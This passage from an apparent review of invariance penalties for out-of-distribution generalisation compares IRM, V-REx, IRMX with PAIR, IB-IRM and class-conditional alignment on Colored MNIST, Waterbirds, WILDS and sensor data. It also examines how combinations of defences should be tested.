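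The advantage grows in proportion to the sample size n, so the problem is limited data. In Qiao and Low's simulations, more data reduced errors on the minority of examples that contradicted the shortcut, even when labels were noisy.

### Colored MNIST with and without noise

Qiao and Low tested this on images by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. They also used Waterbirds+, their version of the Waterbirds photographs, which has two training domains, one with twice as many birds on the unexpected background as the other. The table gives accuracy on the reversed domain for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds+.

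| Method | Digits, no noise | Digits, 10% noise | Digits, 25% noise | Birds, no noise | Birds, 10% noise | Birds, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 81.5 | 64.6 | 50.4 |
| CORAL | 97.1 | 77.3 | 37.2 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 82.6 | 65.6 | 51.2 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 51.9 |
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 47.8 |

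Without noise, ERM learned shape despite the correlation with colour, and no penalty was needed. With 10% noise, ERM lost 19 points, even though shape still predicts the label correctly more often than colour does in the pooled training data. This fits the limited-sample explanation. At 25% noise, as in the original task, colour is also the better predictor in training.

CORAL did no better than ERM at any noise level on the digits, as expected, since its penalty compares features without regard to the label. Among the gradient methods, Fishr reached 67.6% with 25% noise and Fish only 37.7%. Each model was chosen using data from the test distribution. IRM's 73.2% has a standard error of 9.1 points, so it is uncertain whether IRM beats Fishr, but its lead over ERM is large enough to be clear despite this error.

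### How the penalties resist memorisation

Qiao and Low attribute the advantage to how IRMv1 and V-REx change the gradient. Suppose an example has label 1, and the model gives it logit φ and so probability p of being 1. The slope that IRMv1 measures has size φ(1 − p). It is zero at φ = 0, where p is 50%, and grows until φ reaches about 1.28, where p is 78%. It then shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%.

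The squared slope therefore forms a barrier between an undecided prediction and a confident one. With λ = 100, the barrier adds 7.8 to the loss at its highest point, while moving from a logit of zero to complete certainty lowers the ordinary loss by only 0.69. When the logit φ is between about 0.01 and 1.26, the combined gradient pushes it back towards zero. To memorise a wrong label, the model must cross this barrier for a single example. Qiao and Low suspect that the model crosses it only for patterns shared by most of the data.

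V-REx works against memorisation in another way. Memorising examples from one domain lowers that domain's risk below the average. If λ is large, V-REx then reverses the gradient for that domain, which undoes some of the learning. ERM and GroupDRO have no comparable mechanism, though GroupDRO can slow memorisation for a while by giving more weight to the worst domain.

The single-example calculation is only a guide to what happens in training, because a network that has memorised every example still incurs neither penalty. Even so, Qiao and Low trained networks for 20,000 steps, four times the usual length, and found that ERM and GroupDRO led to severe memorisation of the noisy labels but the two penalty methods did not.

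After the usual 5,000 steps with 25% label noise, ERM reproduced 74.5% of the wrong training labels, GroupDRO 54.5%, V-REx 41.2% and IRM 26.8%. These figures may not measure memorisation alone. If colour was assigned based on the labels after they were flipped, as in the original task, a network that predicts from colour would reproduce most of the wrong labels without memorising any images.

### Why the advantage disappeared on photographs

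On Waterbirds+, label noise lowered every method's performance by about the same amount, and IRM did worse than ERM at each noise level. Qiao and Low also found no consistent advantage over ERM on CelebA or on four DomainBed datasets. On PACS with 25% noise, for example, ERM scored 74.5% and IRM 71.0%.

They suggest that pretraining and early stopping leave less time for memorisation. On Waterbirds+ with 25% noise, ERM reproduced 35.1% of the wrong labels and IRM 38.7%, so IRM did not show the resistance to memorisation that seemed to help it on the digits. A shortcut in photographs may also be harder to learn than colour in Colored MNIST. In CelebA, gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair, which would make a network less likely to rely on gender.

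The training domains were also too similar. Qiao and Low say the shortcut's reliability differed between domains by less than two percentage points, but the group sizes they report for Waterbirds imply a difference of about three. The background matches the bird in 96.6% of images in one domain and 93.4% in the other. At those rates, a classifier that used only the background would have an IRMv1 penalty about 30% as large as that of a colour classifier on Colored MNIST. In Bias in Bios, where IRM did well, the shortcut's reliability differed by 19 points.

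The size of the gap is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiments do not isolate it. The biography experiment used a frozen encoder, while the photograph experiment trained a large network, and the two searched for λ differently. A comparison on text makes the gap harder to dismiss as the reason, because a language model's features were evidently not enough to make IRM succeed there. Qiao and Low also used DistilBERT features, for toxic comments, again with two domains that differed only in how many minority examples they contained. Without added noise, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% for ERM, 60.3% for IRM and 73.3% for GroupDRO.

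### Domains made for the purpose and domains found in the data

Earlier work on language had already suggested that the choice of domains matters. In 2021, Dranker, He and Belinkov studied IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In such data, negation words can become a shortcut for "contradiction". Grunenwald and colleagues report in their review that IRM brought limited benefits when the domains were genres of text, such as fiction or travel guides, and did better when the experimenters built domains with different amounts of a known bias. They describe a similar pattern in a 2022 study of invariant language modelling, where the method's benefits were clearer in controlled tests of bias removal than across broad collections of text.

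Someone who can build domains around a known shortcut can often remove the correlation directly, so penalties need to be compared with that option. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examine this option in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* for texts from several sources. For example, 40% of the notes from one hospital might mention drug abuse, compared with 10% of those from another. A classifier can learn to recognise the hospital from its abbreviations and use that to predict whether a note mentions drug abuse. If the first hospital later changes which patients it records, those predictions go wrong.

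Having the hospital as a domain label does not help IRM here. A classifier that recognises the hospital can predict 40% for one and 10% for the other, and both predictions are correct on average. The same classifier is then optimal in both domains, so the shortcut satisfies IRM's constraint. Because each domain contains only one value of the shortcut feature, the feature's relation to the label does not appear to change. Class-conditional alignment, however, detects the problem because notes with the same label get different predictions at the two hospitals. Tan and colleagues derive this alignment as the condition to enforce.

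One study compared 19 methods, including IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, MMD and DANN, on clinical notes and other texts while varying how far the relation between source and label shifted. It concluded that removing this relation from the training data remains a strong baseline. In the hospital example, one could sample the notes so that drug abuse is equally common at both hospitals. This needs no penalty weight λ, but it discards or repeats data and works only for a recorded source or attribute.

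Balancing becomes harder when almost no examples contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) studied this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using small image datasets, very strong shortcuts and validation data that contain the same correlation. They did not test IRM or the other invariance penalties. They applied GroupDRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, and compared it with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on a small balanced set, and with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions.

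The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It alters images just enough to change the network's decision and adds the altered images to the training data. This creates examples that the original data lacked, whereas GroupDRO can only give more weight to the few that exist. It was also the only one of the five methods that did not need group labels.

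Delzer and Bender tested the other four methods both with true group labels and with labels from an automated tool, which groups images by the regions that influenced the network. The tool performed poorly on complex features and very small minority groups, so in practice a user might not have labels good enough for GroupDRO. Choosing settings was also unreliable. If a validation set contains only five images that contradict the shortcut, each one changes that group's measured accuracy by 20 points, so a comparison between two values of λ may depend on a single image.

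## What happens when two invariance penalties are added together?

A second invariance penalty might rule out shortcut predictors that the first one accepts. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding the V-REx penalty to IRMv1, a combination they call IRMX:

Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ₁ × (IRMv1 penalty) + λ₂ × (variance of the risks).

They also developed an optimiser, PAIR, that adjusts the weights during training. In their tests on Colored MNIST, IRMX with fixed weights did worse than V-REx alone, while IRMX trained with PAIR did slightly better than V-REx alone.

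### How V-REx brings back the invariant predictor

Kamath and colleagues' counterexample to IRMv1 shows what V-REx can add. Shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in both training domains, A and B, while colour predicts the wrong label 11% of the time in A and 40% in B. The loss is squared error.

| Predictor | Summed risk | IRMv1 penalty | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.718·X₁ + 0.208·X₂ | 0.646 | 0.0007 | 0.0026 |
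| Zero slope with colour: 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂ | 0.676 | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Best invariant: 0.8·X₁ | 0.720 | 0 | 0 |

A predictor is Pareto optimal for a set of objectives if no other predictor is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The invariant predictor is not Pareto optimal for the ordinary loss and the IRMv1 penalty, because the zero-slope predictor with colour has the same penalty and a lower loss. The zero-slope predictor therefore has a lower combined objective for every λ, and a better optimiser cannot change that.

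Giving the domains different positive weights does not help either. The best predictor for domain B alone beats the invariant predictor in both domains, with risks of 0.323 in A and 0.355 in B. One would need a negative weight, as in risk extrapolation. Weights of −0.345 on A and 1.345 on B imitate a domain where colour is useless and the best predictor is 0.8·X₁.

V-REx provides this extrapolation. Shape is equally reliable in A and B, so the invariant predictor has the same risk in both domains and the variance of its risks is zero. The other two predictors have different risks in A and B. Adding the variance as a third objective makes the invariant predictor Pareto optimal. When λ₁ is very large, the invariant predictor has a lower IRMX objective than the zero-slope predictor with colour if λ₂ exceeds about 4.8.

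### What the combined constraints guarantee

Chen and colleagues state that, in the two-bit problem, a predictor satisfies the original IRM constraint exactly when its IRMv1 slope is zero in every domain and its risk is the same in all of them. This holds however reliable shape is, and it requires only two domains with different colour flip rates. The result covers squared and logistic loss and assumes unlimited data.

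The proof covers only odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both inputs do. Without this restriction, some predictors that use colour also satisfy both constraints. One example outputs 0.8·X₁ when colour is +1 and zero when colour is −1. Under squared loss, it has zero slope and a risk of 0.68 whatever the colour flip rate. The shape predictor's risk is only 0.36, so minimising the ordinary loss still selects it.

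A more serious limit is that, outside the two-bit problem, an invariant predictor can have different risks in different domains. Chen and colleagues show that, for squared loss, its risks are equal if the mean squared label and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in every domain. The regression example from earlier sections violates both conditions. Among linear predictors in that example, only X₁ and the constant zero satisfy IRMv1, and only the shortcut X₂ satisfies V-REx, so none satisfies both. Adding V-REx can therefore cause failure on a problem that IRMv1 solves alone.

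V-REx alone would also select shape in the two-bit problem, so that problem does not explain why IRMX keeps IRMv1. Chen and colleagues justify keeping it with an experiment on Colored MNIST in which they made the training domains more alike. V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's, and they suggest that this is because V-REx's gradient vanishes as the risks converge while IRMv1's persists. This explanation is incomplete, because for a classifier that fits colour alone to the pooled data, the variance of the risks equals the squared IRMv1 slope in each domain, so both penalties shrink at the same rate as the domains converge.

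### Conflicting gradients and two weights to tune

Minimising the ordinary loss makes the network rely more on the shortcut, while the penalties discourage this. In the example above, adding 0.1·X₂ to the invariant predictor lowers the summed risk from 0.720 to 0.669 but raises the variance from zero to 0.0004. Chen and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient of the ordinary loss and the gradient of each of several penalties, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr. The gradients conflicted for all of these penalties and at different penalty weights.

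IRMX adds a second weight to tune, and a fixed weighted sum may be unable to reach the desired solution at any setting. Consider three models with invented scores:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All three are Pareto optimal, but no value of λ gives Q the lowest weighted sum. Q has a lower sum than P only when λ exceeds 1.67, and a lower sum than R only when λ is below 0.6. This happens because Q lies on a non-convex part of the trade-off curve, which bulges away from the straight line between P and R.

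Chen and colleagues argue that a second penalty makes such cases more likely. They do not show that this explains IRMX's results, and in the two-bit example a weighted sum can reach the invariant predictor. But in one experiment, on one version of Colored MNIST, training with fixed-weight IRMX did make a network less invariant. The network had already learned shape from greyscale digits, and training with V-REx or PAIR preserved what it had learned.

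### How PAIR chooses the weights

PAIR uses an existing method for reaching a chosen point on the trade-off curve, including points that a fixed weighted sum would miss:

1. Train with the ordinary loss alone for a set number of epochs.
2. Then, at each step, draw a batch from every sampled domain. Compute the ordinary loss, the two penalties and the gradient of each.
3. Multiply these three values by preferences chosen in advance, usually 1 for the ordinary loss, 10¹⁰ for IRMv1 and 10¹² for V-REx.
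4. Find the direction that would bring the three products closer to being equal.
5. Choose non-negative weights, adding up to 1, so that the combined gradient follows this direction as far as possible without raising the objective with the largest product.
6. Take a gradient step with these weights and return to step 2.

The products are equal only if the IRMv1 penalty is 10⁻¹⁰ times the ordinary loss and the V-REx penalty is 10⁻¹² times that loss. The usual preferences therefore require both penalties to be practically zero. However, PAIR recalculates the weights on the three gradients at every step rather than fixing them at these ratios.

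Computing a separate gradient for each objective over a large network takes a lot of memory. In most experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore used only the final classifier's gradients to choose the objectives' weights, which worked at least as well on Colored MNIST. The two-batch estimate of the IRMv1 penalty can also be negative, which the optimiser does not allow. On WILDS, they multiplied negative estimates by a negative constant, which makes the value positive but also reverses its gradient for that batch.

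### Colored MNIST: the second penalty or the optimiser?

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the original Colored MNIST and on a version based on Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, where shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. All settings were tuned with oracle selection. The table gives test-domain accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs.

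| Method | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
| IRMX with PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Trained on greyscale images | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

Adding V-REx to IRMv1 with fixed weights lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the original version and raised it by 4.8 points on the modified one. Using PAIR instead of fixed weights raised accuracy by 3.4 and 2.1 points, respectively. But replacing IRMv1 with V-REx gives most of the total gain without a second penalty or a new optimiser. PAIR is 0.6 and 0.8 points more accurate than V-REx alone, which is within the variation between runs.

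The fixed-weight result also partly reflects tuning, because both penalties shared one weight in this comparison. Chen and colleagues later tuned the two weights separately, trying seven values for each and six warm-up lengths. This raised IRMX's accuracy substantially above IRMv1's on both versions, but IRMX still did no better than PAIR. PAIR's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less tuning, since it performed well over a wide range of preferences with one learning rate and one warm-up length.

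A regression problem provides further evidence that the optimiser matters. The target is sin(X₁) + 1, and a second input, X₂, is irrelevant but correlated with X₁ in the training data. When the inputs came from two Gaussian clusters, IRMv1, V-REx and fixed-weight IRMX all learned functions that depended on X₂. PAIR's function hardly depended on X₂ in the range of X₁ that both domains covered. Fixed-weight IRMX and PAIR used the same penalties, so the second penalty cannot explain the difference between them.

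### WILDS: a large gain with an unclear source

Chen and colleagues compared nine methods on six WILDS datasets, and PAIR had the best average rank. Scores are percentages, except in the wealth task, where they are correlations.

| Task and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | IRMX, fixed weights | IRMX with PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
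| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Land use in later years, worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Animals at new cameras, macro F1 | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cell images from new batches, accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

Fixed-weight IRMX beat IRMv1 on all six tasks, by up to 20.5 points on the cell images. Switching from IRMX to PAIR added less than two points on four of the five tasks measured in percent. On the fifth, the tumour task, it added seven points, but scores there had standard deviations of about seven points.

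The IRMv1 and IRMX scores are not directly comparable, so the second penalty may not account for most of the difference between them. Chen and colleagues took the IRMv1 scores from earlier papers but ran IRMX themselves, using code written for Fish, the gradient-matching method. Their runs included a warm-up of 5,000 to 24,000 steps of ordinary training before the penalties began. On the cell images, each penalty failed badly alone, but the combination almost matched ERM. The warm-up is a more likely explanation for this than any benefit from combining the penalties.

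A search over the two weights supports this suspicion. On the comments task, IRMX scored 72.5% with both weights at 0.01, where the penalties should have little effect, and 74.3% with the best weights. Fish scored 73.9% on the same task. On land use, the corresponding IRMX scores were 33.6% and 34.4%. Most of IRMX's 18-point lead over ERM on the comments therefore probably comes from the rest of the training set-up. Chen and colleagues also divided the comments by demographic group and toxicity, which could have given the minority more influence.

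PAIR still scored below ERM on the animal and cell tasks. On both, Chen and colleagues froze the featuriser after the warm-up because of memory limits, so PAIR could change only the last layer of a network that ERM had trained. This may have prevented the collapse seen with IRMv1, but it also limited PAIR's ability to remove shortcuts.

### Choosing a model by its penalties

Accuracy on the training domains favours models that use the shortcut. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also takes the penalties into account:

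1. At each recorded step of a run, add up the ordinary loss and the penalties, weighted by the preferences.
2. Discard the early steps, before training has converged, and keep the best-scoring step of each run.
3. Among these candidates, discard any whose validation accuracy falls below a threshold between the lowest and the highest.
4. Choose the remaining candidate with the best score.

A lower weighted loss should be better, although the published procedure takes the maximum of the sum. Chen and colleagues set the preferences by looking at the losses in earlier runs and increasing the relative preference for the penalties a hundredfold.

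In DomainBed tests on single penalties, the rule improved accuracy in the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. With pooled source-only selection, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 24.2%, Fishr's from 9.9% to 22.6%, and GroupDRO's by three points. All three remained far below chance, so the rule only partly solves the selection problem. It also made IRMv1 five to eight points less accurate when tested on the other two domains.

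The rule also brought IRMv1 only a limited improvement on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. It raised accuracy in the worst of the four domains from 35.6% to 37.0%, but lowered the average from 44.9% to 41.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on losses measured on small batches, so noisy estimates of the penalties may partly explain this result.

### Other partners for IRMv1

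V-REx might combine unusually poorly with IRMv1, so a comparison with other penalties is useful. Chen and colleagues combined IRMv1 with five more penalties on the two versions of Colored MNIST, again with fixed weights and oracle selection. IRMv1 alone scored 67.3% and 76.9% in these runs. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, and the next part covers the information bottleneck.

| Partner | Original: partner alone | Original: with IRMv1 | Modified: partner alone | Modified: with IRMv1 |
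|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 68.6 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 81.8 |
| Fishr | 69.4 | 66.2 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| CLOvE | 55.6 | 66.4 | 74.2 | 77.7 |
| IGA | 58.7 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 62.3 | 62.5 | 76.7 | 81.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.5 | 56.1 | 76.0 | 75.7 |

On the original version, none of the six combinations beat IRMv1 alone. On the modified version, IRMv1 combined with Fishr gained 7.8 points over ERM, while their separate gains add up to 7.6. IRMv1 combined with spectral decoupling gained 7.9 points, while their separate gains add up to 7.0. The gains are roughly additive, since both differences are smaller than the variation in IRMv1's own result between runs, which was about three points.

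Adding still more penalties with fixed weights lowered accuracy. IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and the information bottleneck together scored 50.0% on the original version, which is chance, and 69.6% on the modified one. The sum can fail this way because a network that gives every image the same output makes all four penalties zero or nearly zero. PAIR scored 66.9% and 83.5% with the same four penalties, about the same as V-REx alone.

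### IRM with an information bottleneck

IRM can keep a shortcut when the invariant feature already determines the label, as an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) designed the combination in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* for this failure, which V-REx does not address.

Suppose that the shape S is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, and that the background B is 0 or 1 in the training domains and usually equals the label. A classifier that predicts 1 when S + 0.9·B exceeds 0.95 is correct for all four combinations of S and B. It has zero error in every training domain, so it satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error, and adding domains with the same feature values does not rule it out. But if B is 3 in a new domain, the classifier predicts 1 even when S is 0, while a classifier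 that ignored the background would still be correct.

An information bottleneck favours features that contain as little information as possible beyond what is needed to predict the label. Ahuja and colleagues measure the information by entropy, which for binary features is the average number of bits needed to record their values. If the background agrees with shape 90% of the time, recording both takes about 1.47 bits and recording shape alone takes one bit. Background alone also takes one bit, but it gives the wrong label 10% of the time. Shape alone is therefore the lowest-entropy choice that makes no errors.

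The bottleneck alone is not enough when the invariant features predict the label imperfectly. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on two invariant bits together, plus some noise, and a single shortcut bit predicts it better in training. The bottleneck selects the shortcut because the shortcut takes one bit instead of two, while the IRM constraint excludes it because its reliability varies between domains. The combined method, IB-IRM, is meant to handle both cases. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes the aim of IB-IRM as finding the lowest-entropy predictor among the invariant ones that predict well.

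Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM succeeds in linear versions of both cases, whereas IRM alone and the bottleneck alone each succeed in only one. The result for fully informative features requires that invariant features take no new values in the test domain. If they can take new values and there is a gap between the classes in the training data, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well.

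The practical method replaces entropy with the variance of the network's output, since a fixed variance limits how large the entropy can be:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (IRMv1 penalty in domain e) + γ × Var(Φ) ].

This variance term can conflict with IRMv1 even when the network uses only shape. In the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST, the best shape predictor is 0.5·X₁. With γ = 1 and no IRMv1 penalty, the variance term shrinks it to 0.25·X₁, which has a slope of −0.125 in both domains. The colour predictor 0.7·X₂ has a slope of 0.14 in one domain and −0.14 in the other, so IRMv1 penalises the shrunken shape predictor almost as much as the colour predictor.

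Ahuja and colleagues tested the combination on three small linear problems. The table gives mean squared error for the regression problem and error rates for the other two. The invariant features fully determine the label only in the second problem.

| Problem | Training domains | ERM | Bottleneck alone | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 |
| Fully informative features | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
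| Fully informative features | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Partly informative features | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

IB-IRM never beat the better of its two penalties used alone. On the problem that IRM cannot solve, it matched the bottleneck with three domains but failed almost as badly as IRM with six. It also did worse than the bottleneck alone on a dataset of natural images, where Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning might help. They recommend IB-IRM when it is unclear whether the invariant features determine the label. This recommendation is based on protecting against two kinds of failure, so it can hold even if the combination beats neither penalty on a given problem.

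Tests by other researchers were no more favourable. In Chen and colleagues' runs on the original Colored MNIST, adding the bottleneck lowered IRMv1's accuracy from 67.3% to 56.1%. In Qiao and Low's version with 25% label noise, IB-IRM scored 71.3% and IRM 73.2%, a difference well within measurement error. Because the labels in both tests are noisy, shape does not fully determine them, so neither test covers the failure the bottleneck was meant to fix.

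The bottleneck can also speed up training. In the example with binary shape and background, gradient descent eventually stops relying on the background, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that training with the variance penalty can reduce the weight on the background to 0.1% of the weight on shape, while ERM trained for the same time would leave it at 9% or more. This calculation is for the bottleneck without IRMv1.

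### IRM with class-conditional matching

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines IRM with class-conditional feature alignment. This addresses the problem in the earlier example of notes from two hospitals, where a network can satisfy the IRM constraint by recognising the domain.

The Colored MNIST+ dataset was built to test this. In the first training domain 90% of the images have label 1, and in the second 10% do. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first domain and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. The parameter ρ is the share of images that have the expected colour for their label and domain. A network that identified the domain exactly could predict the label with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape. In the test domain, labels are balanced and most images with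 label 1 are red.

Guo and colleagues added class-conditional alignment to IRMv1. Alignment penalises features that reveal the domain, and they tested two forms of it, one using MMD and the other an adversarial domain classifier. They chose models by validation loss on the training domains and averaged test accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
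| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Conditional MMD alone | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.2 |
| Conditional adversarial alignment alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with conditional MMD | 67.1 | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| IRM with conditional adversarial alignment | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

At ρ = 0.80, adversarial alignment alone gained 0.2 points over ERM and IRM alone gained 27.8, but the two together gained 40. The combined gain also exceeded the sum of the separate gains at ρ = 0.85. At ρ = 0.90, adding alignment to IRM brought no improvement, and both IRM and the combination were close to chance. Balancing the labels within each domain did not stop plain IRM from failing.

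Alignment fails alone because it does not penalise a feature that records only whether an image is red. This feature has the same distribution within each class in both training domains. At ρ = 0.80 it predicts the label with 85% accuracy in training and 20% in the test. IRM does penalise it, because a non-red image has label 1 about 98% of the time in the first domain and 33% in the second. Alignment penalises a different shortcut that IRM misses.

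But shape cannot satisfy IRM's condition in these data either, although Guo and colleagues describe its relation to the label as fixed. If that relation were the same in domains with 90% and 10% positive labels, at least 90% of images with one shape would need to have label 1, and at most 10% of images with the other. Shape would then predict the label with at least 90% accuracy, but its accuracy is 75%. Sampling images by label would instead keep the frequency of each shape within a class fixed, which is what class-conditional alignment requires. Exact invariance in IRM's sense cannot explain the large accuracy gains.

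## What happens when a penalty is combined with other kinds of defence?

IRM and class-conditional alignment both change the loss function. A penalty can also be combined with a method that changes another part of training: which examples the network sees, its initial weights, how its layers work, or which weights are kept at the end. In most experiments on such combinations, the other method provided the larger gain. Adding an invariance penalty to that method usually raised or lowered accuracy by a few points at most, though CORAL added much more on one dataset with partly balanced data.

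### How to test a combination

Testing two defences takes four set-ups: ERM, each defence alone, and both together. If A is accuracy, the gain of a penalty on top of its partner is A(both) − A(partner). The interaction measures whether the separate gains add up:

interaction = A(both) − A(penalty) − A(partner) + A(ERM).

If the interaction between two defences is zero, their gains add up. If it is positive, the combination gains more than the sum of the separate gains, and if it is negative, the defences overlap or interfere. Testing three defences takes eight set-ups: none, each one alone, each pair, and all three. Without the pairs, one could credit the third defence with a gain that comes from the other two.

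*High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports results in which the gains from two methods partly overlap. Mixout replaces a random share of a network's weights with their pretrained values at each training step. On OfficeHome, ERM reached 70.46%, averaging the weights during training 71.61%, Mixout 72.14%, and averaging with Mixout 72.66%. Averaging alone gained 1.15 points over ERM and Mixout alone gained 1.68, which add up to 2.83, but the combination gained only 2.20, an interaction of −0.63.

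An interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines four measured accuracies. If these have independent standard errors of half a point, the interaction has a standard error of one point. ERM's standard error in this experiment was 0.70, so chance could explain the overlap.

A ceiling on accuracy can also produce a negative interaction. Suppose two defences each raise accuracy on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST from 10% to 60%. Adding their gains would give 110%, but a network that ignores colour cannot exceed 75%. The combined gain must then be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, even if the defences work in completely different ways.

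Adding techniques one after another does not test for interactions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the winning entry in a contest to recognise objects in unfamiliar surroundings. They added eight techniques in turn, which raised accuracy from 56.6% to 88.2%. Mixing pairs of training images gained 12.2 points when it was added, but it might have gained more or less on its own. They also report that CORAL lowered accuracy by 0.98 points. Without a test of CORAL on the original baseline, we cannot tell whether the other techniques made it redundant or it never suited the task.

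The baseline must also share the combination's training code, as Gupta and Sethi (2026) show in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*. They tested a package that rescales each domain's features by a learned number, penalises differences between the domains' average features, and includes several smaller terms. It is therefore partly a feature-alignment method. In an evaluation of 384 runs on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, the package scored 1.61 points below ERM on average.

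This difference was not significant (p = 0.125, or 0.25 after adjusting for two comparisons). But with only four dataset averages, the main test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even if ERM wins on every dataset, as it did here. A control that used the package's training code with fixed scaling and all the extra penalties switched off scored about 1.66 points below ERM. The full package scored about 0.05 points above this control, so the loss seems to come from other differences in the code. For example, the package processes each domain in a separate batch, which changes how the network normalises its features. A programming error also made one of the planned penalties always zero.

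Each set-up needs a comparable tuning budget. A combination has more settings to tune than any of its parts, so a fixed number of trials covers them less thoroughly, but extra trials give the combination more chances to succeed. IRMX, for example, did much better after a separate search over its two penalty weights. A fair test fixes the number of trials in advance and applies the same selection rule to every set-up, using only source data.

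### More than 410,000 runs on phone sensors

The largest of these tests involved recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained 410,400 models on three-second recordings. They studied two kinds of shift. In the first, they held out one of six datasets, so the users, phones and recording methods could all change. In the second, they held out one of four phone positions (shin, thigh, upper arm or waist), while the other recording conditions stayed the same.

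They combined every option from four groups:

- **Networks:** CNN-PFF, ResNet-SE-5, TS2Vec and IMU-Transformer.
- **Training objectives:** ERM and 12 alternatives. These include V-REx, CORAL, Fish, Fishr, GroupDRO and risk distribution matching (RDM), which compares the full distribution of losses in each domain instead of only the average. IRM was not included.
- **Initialisations:** random weights, or weights from one of two self-supervised methods, LFR and TF-C, which learn from recordings without activity labels. Each method learned either from the training domains or from a separate dataset.
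- **Architectures:** the original network, or one of three modifications. MixStyle and EFD-Mix blend the feature statistics of different examples to imitate new domains. Dynamic Domain Generalization (DDG) builds the network's filters separately for each input from a set of learned templates.

Napoli and Borin tested each alternative objective with up to five combinations of its own settings at each of two learning rates. ERM has no settings of its own, so they varied only its learning rate. They trained every model for 10,000 steps with three random seeds, and chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy on held-out people from the training domains.

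Used alone, no alternative objective was significantly better than ERM on a new dataset, and several were significantly worse. With a new phone position, none differed significantly from ERM. The most successful alternative was ERM++, an improved training recipe rather than an invariance penalty. It trains the classifier before the rest of the network, controls how the network is fine-tuned and averages the weights. Its 0.8-point gain on new datasets was not significant.

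DDG with ERM gained 1.4 points on new datasets, and TF-C pretraining on the training domains gained 1.9 points on new positions. Both gains were significant.

### How each invariance penalty did in combination

The table first gives each objective's average change from ERM when used alone, over all the settings tried. The last column gives the highest-ranked combination that includes that objective, among the ten most accurate for each kind of shift, averaged over the four networks. All changes are in percentage points.

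| Objective | Alone, new dataset | Alone, new position | Best-placed combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | −7.0 | −1.0 | With LFR and DDG, +4.2 on new positions |
| CORAL | −2.0 | 0.0 | None in either top ten |
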